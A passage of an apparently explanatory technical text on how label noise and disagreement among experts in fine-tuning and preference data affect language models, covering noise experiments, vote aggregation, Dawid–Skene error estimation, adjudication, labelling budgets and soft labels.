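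Pretraining may also protect a model from mistakes in its fine-tuning data. Suppose that pretraining has left a model with odds of 20 to 1 that patients with certain symptoms need a specialist, and that experts mislabel a fifth of cases. Each label is then four times as likely to be right as wrong, so an ideal learner would shift its odds by a factor of four for each one. One mistaken "do not refer" label would reduce the odds to 5 to 1, and a second would reduce them to 1.25 to 1. The learner would still refer such patients after two mistaken labels, but not after a third.

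When an expert's mistakes are scattered over many kinds of case, three wrong labels rarely fall on the same kind, but an expert who always wrongly sends one kind of patient home produces three wrong labels after seeing three such patients. Language models do not follow this calculation exactly, but it shows why strong prior knowledge protects a model better against occasional mistakes than against a consistent one.

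*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) provided early support for this view. It tested prompts that contain a few labelled examples and found that replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all the models tested. The models could apparently work out the task without relying on which label was paired with which example.

Later results qualified this. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that the effect of correct labels varied between set-ups, depending partly on model size and how wordy the prompt was. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), when researchers chose prompt examples that resembled the case to be judged, random labels significantly lowered performance on almost every dataset analysed. A legal assistant that adds similar past cases to its prompt would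 be in the same position, so who decided those cases could matter a good deal.

The 2022 finding is weak evidence about expert disagreement for other reasons too. Examples in a prompt do not change the model's weights, and random labels contain no alternative rule for the model to learn. The tests also used tasks with accepted answers, which the model could have learned in pretraining. Pretraining text contains several positions on a contested question, and a model that ignores its examples will probably give the most common one.

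### Random errors in fine-tuning data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three kinds of noise in fine-tuning sets of 10,000 to 20,000 examples. Spelling and grammatical mistakes in the input did little harm and occasionally helped, but wrong outputs did much more damage. The researchers created wrong outputs by swapping "positive" and "negative" for reviews, and by substituting an answer or sentence from elsewhere in the data for question answering and translation. The table shows each model's score after clean training and after training with 40% wrong outputs.

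| Model | Review sentiment (accuracy, %) | Question answering (F1) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 91.3 → 75.5 | 35.5 → 31.6 | 5.1 → 1.8 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.4 → 57.7 | 68.0 → 49.7 | 44.8 → 42.7 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 94.1 → 85.1 | 85.7 → 73.9 | 52.0 → 50.4 |

F1 and BLEU both measure overlap with a reference answer. In the two larger models, performance fell least on translation. This makes sense because an unrelated French sentence doesn't teach the model a different way to translate, so the incorrect pairs don't compete with the 60% that are correct.

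The individual figures are unreliable. The researchers repeated the Llama-2 sentiment test at 40% noise with three other random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples. Accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model that scored 27.2% probably often failed to produce either label. Some of the label flips in the main results also seem not to be random. GPT-2's 75.5% matches a version in which the researchers flipped the labels of especially influential examples. With randomly chosen flips, accuracy was 82.3%.

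Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, studied how training on wrong answers to open-ended instructions affects models of up to 4 billion parameters. They replaced between 25% and 100% of the answers in a set of 11,265 training examples. In one version, each replacement came from an unrelated question. In another, an AI model wrote answers that kept the requested form but contradicted the content.

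As the share of irrelevant training answers rose, average accuracy fell gradually from about 80% to zero, but the models gave irrelevant answers almost all the time only when every training answer was irrelevant. With contradictory training answers, the models reproduced the pattern in about 70% of responses, and about 25% of answers remained accurate even at high levels of contamination. More capable models learned these false patterns more readily, which Scaria and colleagues call a "capability curse".

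Every test used at least 25% contamination. The baseline was the released models, not models fine-tuned on the clean data, so some of the loss may come from fine-tuning itself. Contradicting every answer is also much cruder than the way competent experts disagree.

A wrong conclusion in a training example may matter less if the rest of the answer is sound. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a model trained on worked solutions that all ended in the wrong answer had an average accuracy of 63.1%, only 3.2 points lower than with correct solutions. When every digit in the solutions was corrupted, accuracy fell to 2.7%. Many of the solutions with wrong answers probably contained mostly valid steps. Similarly, a model could learn useful analysis from a policy memo even if other experts would reject the memo's recommendation.

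Researchers have a similar dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the answers that pass an automatic check. Some reported that models learned almost as well from wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that the supposedly all-wrong data contained correct answers. After they fixed this, training on wrong answers lowered results on mathematics benchmarks by 8–10%. Real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5–12% when models had to turn questions into database queries. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports observations consistent with the view that noise mainly slows learning as long as the rewards remain informative on balance. A smaller effective sample size would slow learning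 in much the same way.

### Random and consistent errors compared

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared random and consistent errors in a dataset about the size of those used in expert projects. They fine-tuned Laya, a 395-million-parameter model that reads a message and picks one of several listed options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. A language model wrote and labelled the 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test items.

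With clean labels, accuracy rose from 69.4% before fine-tuning to 74.3% with 143 examples, 82.7% with 987 and 86.9% with all 2,818. The first 987 examples gave about three-quarters of the total gain.

They then corrupted some of the training labels. Random errors replaced a label with any of the other options. Consistent errors always replaced it with the option that models trained on clean labels were most likely to confuse with the correct one. For instance, some questions about logging in were relabeled as questions about passwords. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for Laya and for a simple classifier with no pretraining that uses only the words and letter sequences in a message.

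| Wrong labels | Laya | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | −0.2 | −3.1 |
| 20%, random | −3.4 | −6.9 |
| 40%, random | −8.7 | −19.5 |
| 20%, consistent | −7.4 | −10.1 |

Consistent errors reduced Laya's accuracy more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. The comparison between the models also fits the idea that pretraining protects mainly against random errors. At a 20% error rate, Laya lost half as much accuracy as the simple classifier from random errors, but nearly three-quarters as much from consistent ones. However, the two models differ in more than pretraining, and each of Laya's noise results comes from a single run.

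Random errors in 20% of labels also lowered accuracy more when there was less data, by 5.6 points with 1,413 examples and 3.4 points with the full set. Khan and Misri estimate that the noisy labels were worth 34% as many clean ones in the smaller set and 39% in the larger. The formula for effective sample size gives 36% at this error rate.

At a 40% error rate, the formula gives the full set a value of only 4% as many clean labels, but Laya's accuracy corresponds to about 440 clean examples, or 16%. The formula is for yes-or-no labels, and most of these questions have at least three options, so random errors are spread across the wrong options and the correct label stays well ahead. Consistent errors do not spread out this way, and at a rate of only 20% they also reduced the full set to the equivalent of about 16% as many clean labels.

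Khan and Misri warn that their results are not evidence about human labels. They also used the test items to decide which options to confuse, which may exaggerate the harm from consistent errors. But their test was mild in one respect, because about 80% of the labels for each option remained correct even with consistent errors. An expert with a stricter standard than their colleagues would label nearly every borderline case differently. If that expert labelled the whole dataset, there would be no majority of other labels to correct the model.

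Real annotators do seem to leave traces of this kind. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability while fine-tuning the model. On labels from online workers of varying reliability, it scored on average 2.9 points higher than the best comparable method.

### Noise in preference data

Preference data has a similar problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, raises the probability of the answer the expert preferred relative to the one they rejected. If a label is reversed, training pushes the model towards the worse answer.

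Gao and colleagues examined label noise in 2024, and later tests confirm that it does harm. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports win rates, meaning how often a model's answers beat those of the same model before preference training. In one setting, DPO's win rate was 85.4% with the original labels, 80.4% with 20% of them flipped, and 69.8% with 40% flipped. Across four settings, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate by 16 to 19 points for DPO and by 4 to 12 points for Dr.DPO, a version designed to resist noise.

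Methods designed to handle noisy labels can perform worse when there is little noise. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests one on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons. All methods did worse as noise increased. When an AI model judged the answers, the new method generally did worse than its rivals at low noise and better than ordinary DPO only at high noise. A developer therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the noise rate before choosing a method, and a small dataset rarely provides one.

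*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists existing methods that soften labels, give less weight to uncertain comparisons, or detect and correct labels that look wrong. These methods assume that unusual labels are mistakes. If most physicians in a dataset prefer cautious answers and one prefers direct answers, they could remove much of that one physician's influence, even if the preference is reasonable.

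### Same questions, different answers

Most of these experiments measure how much bad labels lower a model's score against an accepted answer. The third step of the argument instead concerns whether two defensible sets of answers produce different models. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested this with written answers to 200 economics questions. They prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each question, all factually defensible and in dry academic prose. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

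The models differed on new economics questions, as expected, but also on topics absent from the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment. Averaged over these absent topics, an AI judge's score for political lean moved 0.19 to the right with one training set and 0.17 to the left with the other. Even on 62 practical business questions, about topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, the scores shifted by 0.14 and 0.13. Scores on a mathematics test hardly changed, so checking the models' general abilities would not have revealed the difference.

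The effect was smaller in other conditions. Gemma-3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, moved by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Rewriting the answers in a chatbot's usual tone also weakened the shift. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of general training data, the left-leaning set kept about half its effect, and the right-leaning set still had a significant effect on only two of ten topics.

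Language models helped generate these datasets, and every answer in a set leaned the same way. But a real economist might favour both lower taxes and stricter environmental rules, and two economists with opposite politics would still give similar answers to many questions. The shifts in this experiment are therefore probably larger than those most pairs of real experts would produce.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 non-experts in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts related to gender. They then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on the ratings of different social groups.

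| Ratings used in training | Measured quality | Difference in model score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female instead of male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small. Fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues found no significant spillover from one quality to the other.

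This seems to conflict with the broad shifts that Graham and colleagues found, but differences between the two designs could explain it. People within each social group disagreed a good deal, with an alpha of 0.33 to 0.44, so differences between raters largely averaged out. All the groups also rated responses from a single chatbot, while the economics models learned from whole answers in which the facts, emphasis and wording all supported the same view. An expert probably influences a model more by writing example answers than by rating answers, and more alone than as a member of a large group.

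No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned the same language model separately on several individual experts' small datasets and compared the results. The evidence that a model carries experts' differences over to new cases is therefore indirect, and comes from slanted text, social groups, artificial errors, and simpler learners such as the intensive-care models. This evidence makes it likely that the choice of experts has some effect, especially when one or two of them write all the answers. It does not show how much the model would change if one ordinary physician or lawyer wrote the answers instead of another.

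A direct test would be to have several experts answer the same few hundred cases, train a copy of the model on each expert's answers, and compare the copies on new cases that the experts had also judged. This would take several training runs per expert, because the random seed alone can change a model's answers. Pairs of Khan and Misri's models trained on identical clean data with different seeds typically disagreed on 9.5% of the test items. So if models trained on two experts' answers disagreed on 12% of cases, most of that disagreement could come from randomness in training.

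## Combining several experts' labels into one

A developer can make a system depend less on any one expert by having several experts label each case. But training and testing usually require one label per case, so the developer has to combine the experts' answers. The simplest methods are a majority vote for categories and an average for scores. Both assume that each case has one correct answer and that the experts' errors are at least partly independent, so that the other experts tend to outvote or offset one expert's mistake.

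### Votes and shared mistakes

Suppose three experts each judge yes-or-no cases correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

Now suppose all the experts learned the same outdated guideline, which gives the wrong answer on 10% of cases. Each expert is still right 80% of the time overall, because they do slightly better on the other cases.

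| Experts voting | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared mistake on 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| Very many | 100% | 90% |

Adding voters removes only the independent errors, so no panel that shares the guideline can exceed 90%.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single expert. On a type of case that each expert gets right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, and the developer would do better to use the first expert alone. But the developer has to know which expert that is, and there may be no answer key to check against.

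### What averaging does to reliability

For scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters from the ICC of a single rater:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

In the legal memo example, one grader's ICC was 0.50, so the average of three graders has a reliability of 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses agreed much less. With an ICC of 0.269, near the top of their range, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.525, and reaching 0.8 takes about 11 raters. With their lowest ICC, 0.087, reaching 0.8 would take about 42. That number is very rough because the ICC is itself an estimate. If the true ICC were 0.05, the panel would need 76 psychiatrists, and if the ICC were 0.15, the panel would need 23.

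A reliability of 0.8 means that the average mostly reflects differences between the responses, so a second panel from the same profession would produce similar averages. The average may still not match any expert's view. On boundaries, the mean of the three psychiatrists' average scores is 3.16. Panels of forty-two psychiatrists with the same mix of outlooks would consistently average close to 3.16, but that figure would be too low for those who think like Rater A and too high for those who think like Rater C.

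Voting sometimes avoids this problem. If three clinicians refer patients whose risk exceeds 10%, 20% and 30% respectively, a majority vote refers everyone above 20%, which is the middle clinician's threshold. But when experts differ in more than one respect, a vote can produce a combination that none of them accepts. Suppose three clinicians agree to refer a patient only if the risk is high and treatment would help.

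| Clinician | Is the risk high? | Would treatment help? | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's three answers together break the rule, even though every clinician follows it. A model trained on the bottom row would learn not to refer a high-risk patient whom treatment would help. The same problem can arise across cases, where it is harder to see. This may have happened when the vote of eleven intensive-care consultants produced a model that was harsher than most of the consultants' individual models.

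### Estimating each expert's errors

If experts differ in accuracy, a developer would like to give the better ones more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each expert's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. In its example, five anaesthetists read standard forms on 45 patients and put each patient in one of four categories of fitness for a general anaesthetic. The first anaesthetist rated every form three times, some weeks apart, giving seven ratings per patient and 315 in all.

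*Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) reprints all of these ratings. All seven ratings agreed for only 16 patients. The first anaesthetist's three ratings varied for 13 patients, and any two of them differed 19% of the time. Ratings from two of the other four anaesthetists differed 31% of the time. If the first anaesthetist's consistency was typical, well over half of the disagreement between colleagues was the kind of inconsistency found when one person rates the same patient again, and the rest came from stable differences between them.

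Dawid and Skene's model gives every patient one true category and every anaesthetist a table of error rates. The table records how often that anaesthetist gives each rating to patients who truly belong in each category. Given a patient's true category, the model treats all the ratings as independent. The fitting procedure then works as follows:

1. Guess each patient's category from the ratings. Patient 36 received four 3s and three 4s, so the first guess is a 57% chance of category 3 and a 43% chance of category 4.
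2. Treat these guesses as correct, and count how often each anaesthetist gave each rating to patients in each category. This fills in the error tables. Also count how common each category is.
3. Work out each patient's probabilities again. For each category, multiply its frequency by the probability of every rating the patient received, taken from the error tables, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
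4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

If an anaesthetist often disagrees with the emerging consensus, their table shows high error rates and their ratings count for less. The model can also use an expert's habits. If someone often rates category 2 patients as 3, a 3 from them is still fairly good evidence for category 2.

### Too many error rates for 45 patients

Each row of an error table has four rates that add up to 1, so three of them are free. Four rows make 12 free rates per anaesthetist, or 60 for all five. The category frequencies add three more, so the model has to estimate 63 numbers. There is an average of five ratings per number, but the ratings are spread unevenly because few patients belong in categories 3 and 4.

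Swartz and colleagues call the results of the original method unrealistically certain. For patient 36, it gave category 4 a probability of 1.00, although four of the seven ratings were 3s. The reprinted ratings show how this can happen. The original solution puts patients 2, 11 and 36 in category 4 and five others in category 3. Anaesthetist 2 rated all eight the same way, so the estimated probability that this anaesthetist would rate a category 3 patient as a 4 is zero. Because Anaesthetist 2 gave patient 36 a 4, the multiplication in the third step gives category 3 a probability of zero for that patient, regardless of the other ratings. This keeps patient 36 in category 4, which in turn keeps the anaesthetist's estimated probability at zero.

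Bayesian versions of the model prevent such zeros by starting from a prior, a set of assumptions about the error rates that is then updated with the data. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) fitted a Bayesian version to the anaesthetists' ratings, using a prior equivalent to roughly eight imaginary ratings per row, 60% of them correct. With five real patients in the row, the chance that Anaesthetist 2 rates a category 3 patient as a 4 becomes about 8% instead of zero. The most probable category under this version differs from the original solution for four patients.

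| Patient | Anaesthetist 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Original solution | Bayesian refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 36 | 4, 3, 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 38 | 2, 3, 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Four of the 45 patients changed category, and they were half of the eight that the original solution had put in categories 3 and 4. A combined judgment would be most useful for these patients, because the experts mostly agreed on the rest.

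A prior helps, but in a small dataset it can also determine the answer. Swartz and colleagues tried six combinations of priors and constraints. Category 3 was the most likely for patient 36 under all six, with a probability between 0.60 and 0.98. For patient 3, whose ratings were three 1s and four 2s, the probability of category 2 ranged from 0.43 to 0.89, so the most likely category depended on the analyst's assumptions.

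Another remedy is to estimate fewer parameters. Pullin and colleagues describe a model that spreads each anaesthetist's errors evenly over the wrong categories, which reduces the 63 parameters to 23. If all the anaesthetists instead share one full error table, there are 15. Anaesthetists usually miss by one category, however, so spreading their errors evenly is unrealistic. Pullin and colleagues write that the 23-parameter model fits slightly better than the full model, but in the scores they print, the full model does better by 11.7, with a standard error of 3.2.

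Many expert datasets have only two labels per case, which is too few for this approach without further assumptions. Two experts who give yes-or-no labels can produce four combinations of answers. The frequencies of these combinations provide three independent values, but the model has five unknowns (two error rates for each expert and the share of cases whose correct answer is "yes"). With three experts there are seven values and seven unknowns, which is just enough if the experts' errors are independent. Walter and Irwig point out that assuming the most senior expert is always right biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. If a senior and a junior clinician each make independent mistakes on 10% of cases, the junior will seem to be wrong on 18%.

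All of these models treat disagreement as error. *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980), a follow-up with ten anaesthetists and 200 patients, used the same kind of estimate and placed each anaesthetist on a scale from optimism to pessimism relative to the consensus. A pessimist may be making mistakes or may want a wider margin of safety. *ASA physical status classifications*, a survey of how anaesthetists grade patients' fitness, found that ratings varied widely for four patients and that the controversial factors were age, obesity, anaemia and a previous heart attack. Whether obesity alone should lower a patient's grade depends partly on how one defines the grades. An error table can show that an anaesthetist grades obese patients more severely, but it cannot show that this is wrong.

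### Learning expertise during fine-tuning

Dawid and Skene's method settles the labels before any training begins. *REALM*, the method mentioned earlier that estimates annotators' reliability during fine-tuning, combines the two stages. It gives each annotator a single number, β, between 0 and 1, and assumes that

probability of a label = β × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β) / K

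With probability β, the annotator labels the case as the model would, and otherwise guesses at random among the K possible labels. Training adjusts the language model and every β together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. This works even when each case has only one label and voting is impossible, because the model links similar cases.

The gains are largest when annotators differ greatly in quality. One test drew on 4,048 online workers who had judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, using only the 150 who agreed least with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed most. With one label per comment, REALM scored 92.4% and ordinary fine-tuning 84.7%. On labels from trained raters of similar quality, the difference was between −0.2 and +0.4 points. A panel of qualified specialists probably resembles the trained raters more than the online workers.

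REALM also did well when most annotators were unreliable. In a simulation with four-option science questions, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two were right 10% of the time. When all three labelled every question, REALM scored 56.6%, ordinary fine-tuning 44.9%, and training on the majority vote 43.0%. Training on Dawid and Skene's estimates scored 19.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the unreliable majority pulled the estimates towards a false consensus.

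Results for small datasets are less clear. PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, had only 450 training examples. REALM led by 6.7 points after a short training run but by 1.0 point after a run five times as long, which repeated each example about 140 times. The method also has trouble with yes-or-no labels, because judging and guessing are harder to tell apart when there are only two answers. On one two-option dataset, it gave an annotator who was right 90% of the time a β of 0.28. The largest model tested had 780 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

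The formula can't distinguish an expert who disagrees on principle from one who sometimes guesses. Suppose one member of a panel labeling yes-or-no cases applies a stricter standard and so disagrees with the others on 30% of cases. Once the model has learned the majority's standard and is 99% sure of its answers, the β that best fits this expert is about 0.41. An expert who applied the majority's standard to 41% of cases and flipped a coin for the rest would get nearly the same β.

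During training, REALM in effect weights each label by the probability that the annotator was judging rather than guessing. For the strict expert, that probability is about 58% on cases where the expert agrees with the model and about 1% where they disagree. The expert's labels therefore count mainly where they match what the model already predicts, and the 30% that express the different standard have almost no influence. After training, the system discards β and gives everyone the same answer.

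The paper's own tests support this. In one simulation, the two poor annotators made random mistakes, and in another, each made a consistent mistake of their own. On the four-option science questions, the mid-sized model scored 57.9% with the random mistakes and 57.5% with the consistent ones. Such similar scores are a success if the annotators' deviations are errors, as they were here. *REALM* states that it aims to recover a reference answer and distinguishes this from work that tries to preserve disagreement, so a developer who used it to preserve disagreement would be at fault.

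The strict expert might lose influence even without being outnumbered. In a test on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, one simulated annotator was again right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. With two options, the labels alone look the same as those of two good annotators and one bad one. Yet the largest model scored 76% with REALM and 26% with ordinary fine-tuning. Knowledge from pretraining probably led REALM to favour the outnumbered annotator. On a contested question, the same mechanism could favour whichever experts agree with the model's initial predictions.

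### Adjudication

A developer can have people settle the disputed cases instead of relying on a formula. The cheapest way is to add a tie-breaker, a third expert who labels only the cases on which the first two disagree. If each expert is independently right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, the first two disagree on 32%. The final labels are right 89.6% of the time, the same as if all three experts had voted on every case, because a third vote never changes the result when the first two agree. The developer pays for an average of 2.32 labels per case instead of 3.

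A better tie-breaker, who is right 90% of the time, raises the accuracy of the final labels to 92.8%. Even a perfect tie-breaker cannot raise it above 96%, because the first two experts make the same mistake on 4% of cases and nobody reviews those. If the experts' errors are correlated, more of their mistakes go unreviewed. Sending the tie-breaker a random sample of the cases where the experts agreed would give a rough estimate of how many of those labels are wrong.

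Discussion suits medical images because an expert who noticed an important detail can point it out to the others, which a vote doesn't allow. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) used a small set of adjudicated grades to tune a system for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that doctors grade from photographs of the eye. The far larger training set kept ordinary grades. This is a sensible use of specialists' time because tuning means choosing among a limited number of versions of a system, so a few hundred or a few thousand careful labels can be enough. Label noise can also be especially damaging during tuning, as in the earlier example of two systems compared on 200 cases.

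Discussion resolves some disagreements better than others. In a 2018 study of crowd workers, Schaekermann and colleagues found that the outcome of discussion depended partly on how much people disagreed at the start and why. A clinician who overlooked a test result will probably change the label once a colleague mentions it. Two clinicians who made different assumptions about information missing from the file can at least discover that it is missing. But if they apply different standards of risk, they may still disagree after they understand each other's reasoning.

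Clinicians who still disagree after discussing a case may record a single label because the procedure requires one. The junior clinician may defer to the senior one, the better speaker may win the argument, or the person with less time may give in. In the dataset, the resulting label looks the same as one the clinicians agreed on because someone spotted a missed test result. If the senior clinician usually prevails, most of the disputed labels will reflect that person's standard.

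A developer can check for unequal influence by having experts record their labels before the discussion and again, in private, afterwards. If a senior and a junior clinician discussed 40 disputed cases and were equally likely to give way, the senior clinician's original label would be expected to prevail in about 20, and a result outside 14 to 26 would be unusual. Prevailing in 30 would therefore indicate unequal influence, but the developer couldn't tell from the count whether the senior clinician was more persuasive, more powerful or more often right. The reason for each change is more informative, since "I missed the test result" and "I deferred to my colleague" call for different treatment. Private second labels also preserve any disagreement that remains after the discussion.

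### One label per case or several

Money spent on several labels per case could instead pay for labeling more cases. The formula for effective sample size allows a direct comparison of the two options. Suppose a developer can afford 300 yes-or-no labels, each wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others.

| Use of the labels | Error rate of final label | Clean labels it is worth |
|---|---|---|
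| 300 cases, one label each | 0.20 | 108 |
| 100 cases, majority of three | 0.104 | 63 |
| 129 cases, two labels and a tie-breaker | 0.104 | 81 |
| 100 cases, one label each (100 labels used) | 0.20 | 36 |

When there are plenty of cases, one label each is clearly best at any error rate η below one half. Replacing a single label with a majority of three multiplies the value of a case by (1 + 2η − 2η²)², which is always less than 2.25, but triples the number of labels. The extra labels are worth having if only 100 cases exist, as with a rare disease or a new type of legal dispute, because at η = 0.2 they raise the total value of those cases from 36 to 63.

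Most projects are somewhere in between, because finding and preparing a case takes work, such as removing names from a patient's records or writing a realistic policy question. At an error rate of 0.2, three labels per case are better than one when preparing a case takes more than about 1.7 times as much work as labeling it once. Long, carefully prepared cases can easily exceed that.

Research on larger datasets supports the basic result. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that, when the budget is fixed and cases are plentiful, one label per case is better for training if annotators are accurate enough. Dorner and Hardt reached a similar conclusion in 2024 for test sets that compare two yes-or-no classifiers. Such a comparison is still reliable only if the noise is spread fairly evenly, which it was not in the earlier example of systems A and B.

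A developer can also decide case by case when to stop collecting labels. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated ten labellers with a total budget of 15,000 labels, enough for 3,000 cases at five labels each. A method that stopped collecting labels for a case once confidence in the answer was high enough labelled about 50% more data on the same budget in one comparison and 23% more in another. The gain would be smaller in a contested domain, because cases on which experts differ in principle would never reach that level of confidence and would keep using up labels.

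Collecting only one label per case also leaves no way to measure disagreement, so the developer has to guess the error rate on which all these calculations depend. Using 50 of the 300 labels as second opinions would lose at most 18 of the 108 clean labels' worth of information. It would give a rough estimate of the disagreement rate and reveal some of the cases that need discussion.

The developer may also have to choose between a few expensive labels and many cheap ones, for example from specialists and from students. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) examined this choice for language models, with a good label costing $1 and a weak one $0.10. The models trained first on the weak labels and then on the good ones. Averaged over five yes-or-no tasks, buying only weak labels worked best for budgets of up to $64. A mixture was best between $256 and $1,024,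 and buying only good labels was best above that.

Those tasks had accepted answers, and weak labels were simply wrong more often. In law or medicine, students' labels may also differ from specialists' in a consistent direction, for instance by following the textbook more closely. Buying ten times as many student labels would then teach the model the students' standard more thoroughly. Before choosing the cheaper labels, a developer could have both groups label the same 50 or 100 cases and check whether their disagreements mostly go one way.

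## Training on the spread of expert opinion

Developers can keep every expert's label and train a system on the spread of answers, rather than reduce them to one label per case by voting, averaging or adjudication. If three of five clinicians would refer a patient, the training target for that case is 60% "refer" and 40% "do not refer".

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on a competition for systems that learn from disagreement. They list Aroyo and Welty (2015) and Plank (2022) among those who argue that datasets should preserve disagreement instead of eliminating it. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call this approach data perspectivism and apply it to medical decision making, among other fields.

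The simplest argument for training on the spread of expert opinion is that a majority vote makes a 3–2 split look the same as a unanimous panel. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, add that votes can create inconsistencies that no annotator is responsible for. Suppose that two strict clinicians and one lenient one judge a patient, and two lenient clinicians and one strict one judge a very similar patient. The majority labels will differ even though each clinician applied their own standard consistently, and a model trained on those labels will have no information that explains the difference.

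The main argument against training on the spread is that it may just be error. If a case has a clear answer and each of five experts independently gets it wrong 20% of the time, all five will be right only 33% of the time, and the other two-thirds of such cases will look disputed. VariErr, one dataset in the competition, was designed to separate error from real variation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their labels, then judged whether each label and explanation was valid.

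A spread of expert opinion also doesn't show what a user should do. If two clinicians with different risk thresholds disagree about referring a patient, their even split doesn't mean that the patient has a 50% chance of being ill, or that referral has a 50% chance of being right.

### Soft labels

A soft label records the shares of the experts' answers. Developers usually train on it with cross-entropy, the same loss they use for ordinary labels:

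loss = −[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the share of experts who said "refer" and q is the probability the model assigns to "refer". The table compares the loss for a majority label with the loss for the 3–2 split.

| Model's probability of "refer" | Loss, majority label | Loss, soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

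With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain, whereas with the soft label it is lowest when q is 0.60. The gradient, which determines how training changes the model's score for "refer", is q − p. At q = 0.90, the gradient is −0.10 with the majority label, so training raises the score further, and +0.30 with the soft label, so training lowers it.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes drawing one of the recorded labels at random on each pass through the data instead. The average gradient is the same, since 0.6 × (q − 1) + 0.4 × q = q − 0.6. Listing the five clinicians' labels as five separate training examples also gives the same target, so a developer who never combines the labels is already training on the spread, perhaps without intending to.

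A language model can learn this spread and still write answers that don't show that experts disagree. If it learns the 60/40 split perfectly and samples its answers, it will confidently recommend referral for three in five patients with identical records and confidently advise against it for the other two. If it always gives its most probable answer, every patient gets the majority view.

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli fine-tuned a small language model on 2,179 of the pairs and tested it on 467 others. The model's top answer matched the majority about as often with soft labels (77.8%) as with majority labels (76.9%). But soft labels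 raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty about a pair and people's disagreement about it from 0.49 to 0.64.

Kohli also tried label smoothing, which needs no extra annotation because it adds the same fixed amount of uncertainty to every majority label. The correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at all five smoothing strengths. Smoothing makes a model less confident in general but gives it no information about which cases people dispute.

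### What three or five experts can show

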